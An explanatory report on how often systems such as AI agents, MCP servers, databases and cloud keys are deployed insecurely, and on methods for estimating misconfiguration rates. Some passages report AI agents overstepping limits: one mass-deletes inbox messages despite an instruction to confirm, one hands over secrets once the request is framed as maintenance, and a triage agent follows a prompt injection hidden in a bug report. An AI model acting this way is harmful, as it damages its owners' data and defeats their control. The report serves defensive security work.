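# How often systems are deployed insecurely, and what that implies for AI agents

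## What an insecure deployment is, and how an AI agent is configured

An insecure deployment is software that someone has installed and connected without a basic precaution, such as a password, a private network address or limited permissions. The software itself may work as its maker intended. Security researchers have found such deployments for years among databases, cloud accounts and industrial control systems, and they now find them among AI agents. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending email or querying a database. A system's *deployer* is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs it, as distinct from the vendor that made it.

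One example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025 and formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. A deployer runs it on their own computer and gives it orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Its central part is the Gateway, which SecurityBrief UK describes as a locally running service that links the chat apps, the language model and add-on tools called "skills". *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains that these tools let OpenClaw read and write files, run commands, control a web browser and install further extensions from a public marketplace.

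The Gateway also has an administration page, which its developers meant to be used only on the owner's machine. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in early 2026 many owners put that page on the public internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester and founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of exposed pages in a cursory search. A stranger who opened a misconfigured page could read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential in it, collect months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts as the owner, and filter what the owner saw. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, dates one such discovery to 25 January 2026. In that case the researcher also gained full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran, by typing requests into the agent's chat window.

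Bitdefender, an antivirus company, traced the problem to an ordinary mistake with a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it to another program. OpenClaw automatically approved connections that came from its own machine. When the proxy ran on the same machine, visitors' connections also seemed to come from that machine, so OpenClaw approved them. Bitdefender noted that many other installations were properly secured.

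### Exposure, defaults and base rates

A system is *exposed* if it can be reached from the public internet, whether or not it requires a login, though people in this field use the word loosely. *Missing authentication* is worse, because anyone who reaches the system can use sensitive functions without proving who they are. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes pages that have a public address, pages that a scanner can also recognise as OpenClaw even though they require a login, and pages that anyone can use without credentials. A count of exposed systems is therefore a poor guide to how many a stranger could take over.

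A *default* is the setting a product has if the deployer changes nothing. An *override* is a deployer's change from a safe default to an unsafe setting. It matters which one caused a fault, because a vendor can change a default for every new customer, but an override is the deployer's decision. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, OpenClaw's documentation page *Network exposure* states that the Gateway on an ordinary computer listens only for connections from that computer. In a container, it listens on every network interface so that traffic forwarded into the container can reach it. Whether the internet can also reach it depends on how the deployer has connected the container.

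*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, lists three ways Gateways became public: misconfiguration of Docker (a widely used container program), deployment on a cloud server, and the user's explicit choice. Only the explicit choice is clearly an override. With Docker, even a careful deployer may believe that a port is closed when it is open, because traffic to a port that Docker has published does not pass only through the computer's usual firewall rules.

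The *base rate* of a fault is the share of deployments in a defined population that have it. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, of which 162 described concrete security concerns. These figures give the share of posts that raise such a concern, but they can't be used to estimate the share of installations that have a fault. People post about problems they have noticed, and one installation can produce many posts or none.

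A *reference class* is the group of past cases whose rate someone uses to estimate the rate for a new case. For example, an analyst might use how often databases are deployed insecurely to guess how often agents are. A *remediation rate* is the share of faulty systems that deployers have fixed or taken off the internet within a stated time.

### Why an update does not cure a misconfiguration

A software bug is a fault in the vendor's code. OpenClaw has also had bugs, including one listed as CVE-2026-25253 in CVE, the public catalogue of known product flaws. Zheng and colleagues explain that in versions before 2026.1.29, a specially made link could make OpenClaw connect to an address in the link and send the owner's access token there. Whoever received the token could take control of the agent. Installing version 2026.1.29 removes this bug.

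The same update does not help an owner who has put the administration page on a public address without a login, because an ordinary update replaces the vendor's code and keeps the owner's settings. Scanners that look for outdated versions will also miss the problem if the version is current.

A fault that looks like the deployer's mistake can come from an assumption in the code, as with the misplaced trust in local connections. GitLab lists an advisory for a related case, in which requests arriving through a proxy could bypass the password on OpenClaw's link to the messaging program BlueBubbles. The developers treated this as a flaw and patched it. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the Gateway will not start on a non-local address unless the deployer has configured a login, and it rejects requests from an undeclared proxy on the same machine. Vendors can therefore write code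 that blocks some misconfigurations, but they cannot do the same for a choice that is dangerous in one setting and reasonable in another.

Many faults in agents are of that second sort. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from a security company, describes three developers who had switched off approval of individual commands on their coding agents. Their working environments also held credentials that could reach the company's live database. During routine debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The tables were temporary, the deletions were part of the work, and the company lost no data, but nothing in the set-up distinguished temporary tables from critical ones. Every component behaved as documented, and no single setting was at fault. The case is an anonymised illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such set-ups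 are. Salomon and colleagues hold that a version update is "rarely sufficient" for such faults, because somebody has to reduce what the agent can reach or put a check in front of it.

### Model servers and tool servers

Ollama is a program that runs language models on a person's own hardware, so that other software can send prompts to it without going through a commercial service. Unlike a personal agent such as OpenClaw, Ollama by itself only answers prompts. It becomes part of an agent when another program connects its answers to tools.

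An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard introduced in 2024. One server might search a company's issue tracker, and another might run queries on a database. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes how the agent's software connects to a server, retrieves a list of its tools and the inputs each one takes, and then calls the tool it needs.

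To do this work, the server usually needs access to the system behind it, and some servers store a credential for that access. If such a server requires no login, it will use its credential for anyone who calls. The system behind it receives a well-formed request from an authorised account and answers it. Wiz points out that this misuse is hard to notice because there are no failed logins to raise an alarm. Anonymous access is not always a fault, however; that depends on what an anonymous caller can do. Some MCP servers offer only public information, and others show their list of tools to anyone but require a login to run them.

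The first widely used version of the Model Context Protocol had no login mechanism. Its maintainers added one in March 2025, but the specification describes authorization as optional. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent, and communicate with it directly instead of over the web, take their credentials from the local environment. A July 2026 revision, which the maintainers called the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026), brought authorization closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, two common standards for logging in on the web. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that the revision did not make authorization compulsory. A server can follow the standard in full and still let everyone in, so the deployer decides whether to require authorization.

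### The settings that decide what an agent can do

Eight settings determine who can reach an agent and how much damage it can do. The choices below follow the advice from six government cyber security agencies in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the survey of attacks on agents in *SoK* (2026), and the vendors' documentation.

| Setting | Safe choice | Unsafe choice |
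|---|---|---|
| Network address | Listen only on the agent's own machine; connect from elsewhere through a private tunnel | Listen on every interface, or forward a public port to the agent |
| Authentication | A long random token, or the organisation's login system | No login, or automatic trust in "local" connections |
| Tools | A short approved list that fits the task | Every available tool, including unreviewed extensions |
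| Credentials | Short-lived keys that cover one task | Long-lived administrator keys in a plain text file |
| File and command permissions | One working folder, under an account with few rights | The whole disk and any command, as administrator |
| Human approval | A person confirms each consequential action | Auto-approval of everything |
| Isolation from the host | A container or virtual machine that holds nothing else of value | The computer that holds the owner's files and accounts |
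| Outbound network access | Only destinations on a list | Any address on the internet |

A *long-lived credential* is a key or password that stays valid until someone revokes it. *Auto-approval* is a setting that lets an agent act without asking its user to confirm each action.

A login controls who gets in but does not necessarily limit what they can do afterward. OpenClaw's shared token, for example, gives full operator rights to anyone who holds it, including a colleague who borrows it from the deployer. The agencies give similar examples of permissions that are too broad from the start: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

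Restrictions on files, commands and tools work only if something other than the language model enforces them. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it mass-deleted messages in her inbox anyway. Her instruction was text that the model could fail to follow. A model's own refusal can also fail. In Wiz's tests, one agent refused a blunt request for secrets, then carried out the same action once the testers described it as routine maintenance.

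Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission rules that the program around the model enforces whatever the model tries to do. A rule can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval, and a denial overrides any conflicting permission. But a rule against a command matches the usual way of writing it, and can miss the same program invoked in another form. An agent whose web tool is blocked can also still reach the internet if it can run other commands that fetch pages. For limits that must hold, Anthropic directs users to a sandbox, which restricts file access and network traffic however the model writes a command.

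Of all the settings, the default for human approval depends most on what the vendor assumes about the user. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host computer without asking, and describes this as intentional for a single trusted owner. A person who installs it on a laptop and changes nothing therefore gets a safe network address, a login and no approval prompts. For exposed deployments, OpenClaw recommends starting with all commands denied and loosening one control at a time. Claude Code also has a mode that skips approval, which Anthropic says to use only in containers or virtual machines where the agent cannot cause damage.

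Isolating an agent in a container protects the host computer but not the accounts whose keys are inside the container. In the case that MITRE recorded, the agent ran in a container, and the researcher could still read the credentials for its connected services.

These faults also occur together. A single Reddit report that Akhond and colleagues analysed involved an exposed Gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and too little logging. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) covers two professional systems with similar combinations of faults. Both allowed agents to run any code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and open outbound connections.

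### How an attacker reaches an agent that is not exposed

A private address and a strong password keep strangers from connecting to an agent, but the agent still reads text that strangers wrote. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a document, and the language model treats it as an order. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware.

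In January 2026 an attacker used this method against Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker exploited several further weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update, which left thousands of systems with a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for.

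An agent's other settings matter even when its network address and login are configured correctly. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the private data to an attacker. An assistant that manages its owner's email has all three almost by definition, unless the deployer restricts where it can send information.

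Most of the settings in the table are well known. Administrators have heard the advice about passwords, private addresses and limited permissions for decades. How often will deployers omit these precautions when they set up an agent, and what makes them more or less likely to do so?

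## How to measure a misconfiguration rate

Researchers measure how often deployers omit a precaution by examining a set of deployments and dividing the number that lack it by the total. The rate depends heavily on which deployments they examine and how they test them. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) is a well-documented example. On 3 June 2021, researchers from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Google scanned nearly every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. They were looking for administration pages and programming interfaces that let a stranger run code or control a database without logging in. Their results predate today's AI agents, but the same procedure works for agents.

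### Defining the fault and the population

The first step is to define the fault narrowly enough to test for it. Karl and colleagues looked only for missing authentication. They excluded weak logins, such as "admin" used as both name and password, partly because checking for them would have meant trying to log in to other people's systems. They also excluded bugs that let an attacker bypass a working login. They included half-installed websites. Content management systems such as WordPress let whoever first opens the installation page choose the administrator's password, so a stranger who gets there before the owner can take over the site.

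Definitions can change a rate a lot, as two studies of MCP servers show. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% lacked an OAuth login. Some of those servers may require another kind of key, so the share open to anyone may be lower. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found "unauthenticated network exposure" in 9.57%. That category includes code that switches off the login, accepts connections on every network interface, or lets any website's scripts call the server. Some of that code may never run on a public address. The two percentages measure different faults in different populations, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, and neither corrects the other.

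A study must also define which systems it counts. Karl and colleagues reviewed 25 popular open-source applications, five in each of five categories: tools that build software automatically, content management systems, programs that manage clusters of computers, notebooks in which users write and run code, and control panels. They kept 18. Nine had no login by default (or, for content management systems, none until installation was complete), four had been insecure by default in older versions, and five became unsafe only if the deployer changed a setting. The team chose products by their stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which they concede is a poor guide to actual use, so the results describe these 18 products and not software in general.

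### Finding candidates and checking them

The scan had three stages, each slower and more selective than the one before. First, a fast program tried 12 ports on each of about 3.5 billion addresses to see which would accept a connection. A port is a numbered channel on a computer, and many products have a usual one. A second program compared the web responses with 90 short text patterns typical of the 18 products, and identified 2,507,526 hosts, or computers on the internet, that ran at least one of the products. Finally, a scanner called Tsunami ran a test written for each product and found 4,221 hosts without authentication.

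The team rented 64 large machines and finished the scan in about 22 hours. A slow scan can count the same computer twice, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses. The team also took each batch of addresses through all three stages before starting the next, so that fewer hosts would disappear between stages.

Tsunami only requested pages and never submitted a command or changed anything. If a page with the dangerous function opened without a login, the host counted as faulty. This was not certain proof, because a page can open even if its function doesn't work. Running code on each host would have settled the matter, but the team considered that neither ethical nor legal. Padilla's tests of MCP servers sent inputs designed to trigger flaws. Such tests give stronger evidence of a fault but pose a greater risk to other people's systems.

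Some studies skip this last stage and infer the fault from a service's *banner*, the text it sends to identify itself and often its version. Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, tested how well that works. They took vulnerability labels from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and sent harmless requests to the same systems to check for the flaws directly. More than 95% of Shodan's banner-based labels were false. For two flaws, Shodan used both banners and direct checks, and the two methods did not agree on a single system.

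Huang and colleagues also tried their direct checks on systems they had set up themselves, so they knew which were vulnerable. Every system the checks flagged was vulnerable, but the checks found only 79% of the vulnerable systems, missing four. The study concerned software bugs, and banners are probably even less useful for finding a missing password, because the same version of a program can run with or without one.

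### How the denominator changes the answer

Dividing 4,221 by all the hosts that Karl and colleagues identified gives a rate of 0.17%. WordPress accounted for 58% of those hosts and Kubernetes, a program that manages clusters of computers, for another 28%, so the overall rate mostly reflects these two products. Other denominators from the same scan give very different rates:

| Population | Without authentication | Hosts found | Rate |
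|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 products | 4,221 | 2,507,526 | 0.17% |
| All except content management systems | 3,598 | 926,596 | 0.39% |
| Kubernetes | 495 | 706,235 | 0.07% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 313 | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Hadoop | 556 | 923 | 60.2% |
| Docker | 657 | 893 | 73.6% |

Even Docker's misconfiguration rate depends on the identification stage. About 120,000 addresses had Docker's usual port open, but the scan recognised only 893 hosts as Docker interfaces. Counting every open port as a Docker installation would give a rate of about 0.5% instead of 73.6%.

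These rates cover only installations that can be reached from the internet, not those on private networks, so they don't measure the share of all installations that lack a login. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 companies run a program, 100 of them put it on the internet, and 70 of those require no login. In a scan, 70% of the installations found would be open, but only 0.7% of the companies have exposed the program without a login. Someone who finds a copy of the program on the internet should start from a 70% chance that it is open. A company that is about to install it, and doesn't yet know whether the installation will end up exposed, should start from a 0.7% chance of exposing it without a login.

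An internet scan can miss systems that were deployed securely. Karl and colleagues found eight hosts running the notebook program Polynote, and all eight lacked a login, although the download page warned users about the danger. Users who heeded the warning may have kept their notebooks off the internet, and the scan would not have counted them, so the result doesn't show that everyone ignored the warning.

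### Comparing safe and unsafe defaults

Karl and colleagues recorded each product's default setting, so we can pool their counts for products with the same default. The table below leaves out content management systems, because they are open only until someone completes the installation.

| Default | Products | Without authentication | Hosts found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | GoCD, Docker, Hadoop, Nomad, Zeppelin, Polynote | 2,068 | 4,675 | 44% |
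| Insecure in old versions, then changed | Jenkins, Jupyter Notebook, Adminer | 396 | 18,610 | 2.1% |
| Secure | Kubernetes, Consul, JupyterLab, Ajenti, phpMyAdmin | 1,134 | 903,311 | 0.13% |

The rate for products with insecure defaults is about 350 times the rate for products with secure ones. Karl and colleagues conclude that users rarely change defaults, even for critical security settings, and that requiring a login by default is a good solution. The difference in rates fits that conclusion, but the default alone cannot explain all of it.

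One reason is that two products dominate the secure group. Kubernetes accounts for 78% of the group's hosts, and phpMyAdmin, a control panel for databases, accounts for another 20%. Without these two products, the group's rate is 2.0% (243 of 12,108), and the ratio falls from about 350 to about 22.

A second difficulty is that deployers choose which systems to expose to the internet. Cluster tools such as Hadoop are mostly meant for private networks, and careful deployers usually keep them there, so the exposed ones are disproportionately careless or accidental cases. A website owner, however, might put phpMyAdmin online on purpose, behind a password, and every well-protected page like this lowers the misconfiguration rate for the group with secure defaults. The two groups' rates could therefore differ even if defaults had no effect.

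Some of the classifications are also debatable. Karl and colleagues class Docker as insecure by default, but a standard Docker installation accepts commands only from its own machine until the deployer opens a network port. Without Docker, the rate for insecure defaults is 37%, still far above 2%. Defaults therefore probably matter a great deal, though the scan cannot show how much.

It is better to compare versions of a single product that changed its default, because much else about the product stays the same. Jupyter Notebook began requiring a password with version 4.3 in December 2016. Karl and colleagues report that very old versions made up less than 5% of the servers they found in 2021, but 80% of the open ones. By those figures, more than half of the very old servers were open, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest.

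However, the same paper reports that most of the insecure notebooks were running releases from shortly *after* the change. Those releases required a password by default, so the deployers must have removed it. The team found many complaints from users who could no longer open notebooks they had used for years. A question about the problem on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, had more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer explained how to remove the password, with a warning that doing so was "very unsafe".

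Both passages can be true if "very old" includes releases from just after the change. But the 80% would then mix servers that never had a password with servers whose deployers had removed one, so it could not show how well the new default worked. In any case, after the default became safer, some servers were insecure because of an override rather than an omission.

### Following faulty systems over time

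A single scan is more likely to catch a fault that lasts for months than one that lasts for an hour. For example, only 345 of about 1.46 million WordPress hosts were open when scanned, but many more may have been open briefly while their owners were installing WordPress. To estimate how long faults last, researchers have to check the same systems repeatedly.

Karl and colleagues rechecked the 4,221 open hosts every three hours for four weeks. About 10% stopped being open within the first six hours. After that, the number of open hosts fell by 5 to 10% a week, and more than half were still open at the end. Only 139 (3.2%) were online with the fault fixed, while 1,823 (43.2%) had gone offline or behind a firewall.

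Together these two groups give a remediation rate of about 46% after four weeks, which is probably too high. A host whose provider gave it a new address would appear to have gone offline. On some of the "fixed" sites, an attacker may have completed the installation and locked the owner out.

MCP servers seem to come and go much faster. Padilla confirmed 464 of them in one scan, and 41.6% had disappeared about 72 hours later. The figure covers all confirmed servers, not only the faulty ones, so it isn't a remediation rate. Padilla takes it as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without a security review, but a server can also vanish from a scan because it moved to another address or failed to respond that day. With so much turnover, a scan that takes several weeks would combine servers that were never online at the same time.

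How long a fault lasts matters because attackers also scan the internet. To measure how quickly attackers arrive, Karl and colleagues set up a *honeypot*, a decoy system that records what attackers do, for each of the 18 products. They left the honeypots open for four weeks from 9 June 2021. They counted an attack only if the attacker ran a command, and treated commands from one address within 15 minutes as a single attack.

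The honeypots recorded 2,195 attacks, and attackers compromised 7 of the 18 applications. Hadoop received 1,921 of the attacks, which makes the total less informative. The team also restored each honeypot after a successful attack, so attackers could return, and five attackers carried out about two thirds of all the attacks. The time before the first attack is more useful to a deployer. It was less than an hour for Hadoop, just under seven hours for Docker, and about 15 days for the content management system Grav. In the sample of compromised machines the team examined, most attackers were mining cryptocurrency.

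Nobody attacked the honeypot for Nomad, another cluster manager, although the scan had found 729 open Nomad hosts. One honeypot per product, observed for only four weeks, isn't enough to establish that an open Nomad system is safe. Honeypots help to estimate what happens to systems that are left open, but they don't measure how many deployers leave them open.

### Decoys, duplicates and missing systems

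Other people's honeypots can seriously inflate counts of exposed systems. According to SC Magazine's *Overabundant honeypots present cyber data accuracy challenges*, a Shodan search returned more than 240,000 hosts that looked like servers for Confluence, a program for company wikis, but only about 4,000 were real. The figures come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerable systems. It reports the same problem with many other products.

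Decoys that are identified as real systems but don't show the fault add only to the denominator, which lowers the measured rate. Decoys that also imitate the fault add to both the numerator and the denominator, and can push the rate well above its true value.

Censys' *Unmasking Deception* points out that no law requires a host to identify itself truthfully. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, has found some decoys by looking for implausible patterns. In one case, the number of hosts that appeared to run Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks, doubled almost overnight. The number of services had also risen faster than the number of hosts, because single hosts were falsely reporting many products at once. Karl and colleagues found a similar pattern in 3 million hosts that appeared to have every port open. They connected to some of these,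 found none of the expected applications, and excluded all 3 million from their port counts.

Duplicates can inflate a count. The same application may answer on several ports, so Karl and colleagues counted it once per host. Lists of software also contain copies. Of the 113,927 MCP servers that Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected for *Rethinking MCP Security*, only 64,611 were unique. If people copy faulty servers more often than sound ones, or less often, duplicates will distort the rate as well as the total.

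A scan also misses systems. Karl and colleagues checked only common ports, so they overlooked any deployment on an unusual one. They also contacted IP addresses rather than website names, so they missed sites that share an address with others. They therefore regard 4,221 as a lower bound. MCP servers are even harder to find because they have no usual port. Padilla combined eleven sources, including software registries, MCP directories and scan databases, and concluded that no single one covers the population adequately. Even so, the four scans confirmed only 640 servers, while Censys had counted more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026. Published counts of exposed OpenClaw and Ollama installations also conflict, partly because researchers looked in different places and at different times.

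Some systems, such as MCP servers that offer only public information, are open on purpose, and a test that checks only for a login will record them as misconfigured. Karl and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing functions that few owners would knowingly offer to strangers. A researcher studying MCP servers has to judge each one by its tools.

### False alarms from scanners

That judgement is hard to automate. Chen and colleagues ran existing security scanners on their collection of MCP servers, and the scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Different scanners also gave conflicting results.

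The hand check shows only that 96.89% cannot serve as a base rate. It doesn't justify halving that figure to conclude that about 48% of MCP servers are risky, because the check concerned alerts, and one server can have many. If each flagged server had four alerts, and each alert independently had a 40% chance of being real, 87% of the flagged servers would still have at least one real problem. If the real alerts were concentrated in a few servers, the share would be far lower.

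*VIPER-MCP* (2026), which compares several scanners on 260 servers, offers an explanation for the false alarms. One scanner often took ordinary abilities, such as reading files, as evidence of compromise. Another used a language model to classify tools from their descriptions instead of their code, and it labelled tools unsafe because they were powerful. But tools for agents are often powerful by design, so a scanner needs to check whether the wrong person can use them.

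The gap between alerts and real faults is even wider in *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro. They used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable. They set a stricter standard than Chen and colleagues, since a flaw can be real without being exploitable.

Kraishan corrected the observed rates for false alarms. One person labelled 294 alerts as real or false, 42 for each of seven kinds of fault, and Kraishan multiplied each fault's observed rate by the share of its labelled alerts that were real. For unauthenticated exposure, 71% were real, which reduced the rate from 9.57% to 6.83%. For command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command, only 17% were real, which reduced the rate from 1.06% to 0.18%.

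This method removes false alarms but doesn't count the faults the scanner missed. Kraishan also had 120 unflagged files checked, and two (1.7%) contained a real fault. In both, a server passed a caller's credential on to another service. The corrected rate for that fault is only 0.54% of servers, so the scanner may have missed more cases of it than it found, although Kraishan regards 1.7% as a small miss rate.

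### Correcting a rate for false alarms and missed faults

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and they use a formula that corrects for both kinds of error. It needs two facts about the test. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty systems that the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound systems that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged systems are a mixture of faulty ones that the test caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

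observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain its derivation and its limits:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

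In a hypothetical scan of 10,000 servers, 200 (2%) have no login. The scanner's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 180 of those 200. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. In total it flags 670 servers, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. The formula gives the true rate: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02.

Only 27% of the alerts in this example are real, although the scanner correctly clears 95% of sound servers. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for that share, which depends on how common the fault is. If 20% of the servers had no login, 82% of the same scanner's alerts would be real. The share of real alerts that Kraishan measured therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different collection of servers.

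The corrected rate is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the researcher in the example assumed a specificity of 97% instead of 95%, the formula would give a true rate of 4.3%. At 93%, it would give a negative rate, which is impossible and means that the assumed accuracy does not fit the observed rate. The formula also fails for a test that flags sound systems as often as faulty ones, because such a test gives no information about the true rate.

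An estimate can remain very uncertain after correction. In an East African survey reported by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty arose because the study that had measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. Likewise, anyone checking a security scanner needs to test it on many correctly configured systems as well as misconfigured ones.

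Measuring rare faults requires an especially accurate test. Karl and colleagues found 495 open hosts among 706,235 running Kubernetes. If their check had wrongly flagged one secure host in a thousand, it would have produced about 700 false alarms, more than the number of open hosts they found. Its true error rate must therefore have been lower, but even a much lower rate could account for a good part of the 495. For Docker, an error rate of one in a thousand would have added no more than one false alarm to the 657 open hosts. Karl and colleagues consider false alarms highly unlikely because they wrote a specific check for each product, but they could not rule them out without running code on the hosts.

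The correction also assumes that the test is as accurate on the systems in the survey as on the ones used to check it. A scanner that performs well on databases may perform badly on MCP servers, where a missing login is sometimes deliberate.

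## Rates found in databases, cloud accounts and industrial control systems

Before AI agents came into use, security researchers were counting databases without a login, old unrevoked cloud keys, and industrial controllers connected directly to the internet. Each group is a possible reference class for agents. A company that monitors cloud accounts can see both secure and insecure settings among its customers, so it can report what share are insecure. Researchers who scan for databases and controllers often have only a count of the insecure ones, without the total needed to calculate a rate.

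### Databases without a login

Much of the research on open databases concerns *NoSQL* databases, which are popular with web developers because they are easy to install and expand. In August 2015 the Swiss security firm BinaryEdge found more than 39,000 installations of one such database, MongoDB, that anyone could read without logging in, according to The Register's *Misconfigured Big Data apps are leaking data like sieves* (2015). The firm also found more than 118,000 open installations of Memcached, a program that websites use to keep data in memory.

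By January 2017 attackers were searching for open databases and holding their contents to ransom. They encrypted the data, or copied it and deleted the original, and left a note demanding payment in bitcoin. Some deleted the data without keeping a copy, so a victim who paid got nothing back. Rapid7, a security company that regularly scans the internet, blamed the products' default settings. Most of these products accepted connections on every network address and required no login, so that newcomers could easily try them. A developer who kept these settings on a public server exposed real data. MongoDB's maker later changed its default.

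Rapid7's scan that month found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, 18,000 servers running the search database Elasticsearch, and 4,500 running CouchDB. Attackers had captured 50% of the MongoDB servers, 58% of the Elasticsearch servers and 10% of the CouchDB servers. The low figure for CouchDB may reflect timing rather than more careful users, since news reports from the time describe attackers starting with MongoDB, then moving on to Elasticsearch and CouchDB.

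Rapid7 does not log in to the systems it scans, so it could recognise a captured database only if the database was still readable without logging in. At least 50% of the MongoDB servers in the scan therefore lacked authentication. The other half may have included both password-protected servers and open ones that attackers had not yet reached.

The captured servers were still open after losing their data, and Rapid7 reports that several groups of attackers sometimes hit the same server in turn. This is good evidence that even a destructive attack does not reliably make an owner close a server at once, but weaker evidence that owners ignored the damage. The attacks were still going on during the scan, so some owners may not have noticed yet, and some of the databases held only test data that nobody missed. The scan also could not find servers that owners had already closed, so it can't show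 what share of victims fixed the fault.

*NoSQL Breakdown*, a study presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2020, covered a more clearly defined population. The researchers built a tool that scans IP addresses for NoSQL databases and tests how each one is configured, without storing its data. Between October 2019 and March 2020, they scanned 67,725,641 addresses at several cloud providers and found 12,276 misconfigured databases. They also linked 742 websites to databases that let anonymous users write as well as read, so an attacker could tamper with the data behind those sites.

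Dividing the two main figures gives one misconfigured database for every 5,500 addresses, or 0.018%. A cloud provider could use that rate to estimate how many open databases to expect on its network, about 180 per million addresses. The rate is little help in estimating how likely a given database is to be open, because most addresses have no database. The misconfigured databases would be 61% of the total if the addresses held 20,000 databases, but 6% if they held 200,000.

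The three counts also don't show a trend. BinaryEdge's 39,000 MongoDB installations were all open. Between 28,000 and all 56,000 of Rapid7's were open, so the number of open installations could have fallen or risen since 2015. *NoSQL Breakdown*'s count of 12,276 covers several database products but only some cloud providers. Rapid7 warned that its numbers would differ from other people's, partly because it skips networks at their owners' request and many others block its scans.

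### Old keys in cloud accounts

Cloud providers put their programming interfaces on the public internet so that customers can manage their servers and data from anywhere. A program that uses the interface has to prove its identity, often with a long-lived key. Anyone who copies that key, for example from a laptop or a build script, can do whatever its owner is allowed to do. The longer a key stays valid, the more chances it has to leak. An attacker still has to obtain the key first, whereas a storage bucket left open to the public can be accessed without one.

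Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examines the accounts of thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. In September 2026, 30% of users on Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. On Google Cloud, the share of service accounts (identities for programs) with a key that old rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period. Among applications registered with Microsoft's login service, Entra, the share peaked at about 17% in 2024 and fell to about 13% in 2026.

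Datadog included only users, service accounts and applications with at least one active key. The 30% is therefore a share of AWS users who have active keys, not of all AWS users. It is also not a share of companies that use AWS, because one company may have hundreds of these users.

The rise on AWS and Google Cloud could have happened without deployers becoming more careless. Suppose a company has 100 users, each with one key, and 20 of the keys are more than three years old. It moves 40 users with newer keys to credentials that expire within hours. The share of old keys rises from 20% to 33% (20 of the remaining 60), although the number of old keys hasn't changed.

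Other Datadog figures suggest that something like this has happened on AWS. The share of organisations whose staff log in to AWS only through a central login system rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. Among organisations that deploy software to AWS with GitHub Actions, a popular automation service, the share that used only short-lived credentials to do so rose from 37% to 54%. Deployers seem to be adopting safer methods for new work while leaving old keys in place, but this is a guess, because Datadog publishes shares and not the number of keys.

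The same explanation doesn't work for Microsoft. Only 5% of organisations that deploy to its cloud from GitHub Actions use short-lived credentials exclusively, yet Microsoft Entra has the smallest share of old keys. Entra's keys seem to be replaced more often. 66% of its applications have a key created in the past year, compared with 43% of AWS users and 41% of Google Cloud service accounts.

A *data perimeter* is a rule that refuses any request from outside a trusted account or network, even if the request has a valid key, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS had a data perimeter in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. It counted an organisation that had even one such rule, perhaps on a single storage bucket. Two kinds of policy can protect many accounts at once, but only 2.3% of organisations used one and 0.4% used the other. Datadog also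 counted some newly released types of rule in 2026, which may explain part of the increase.

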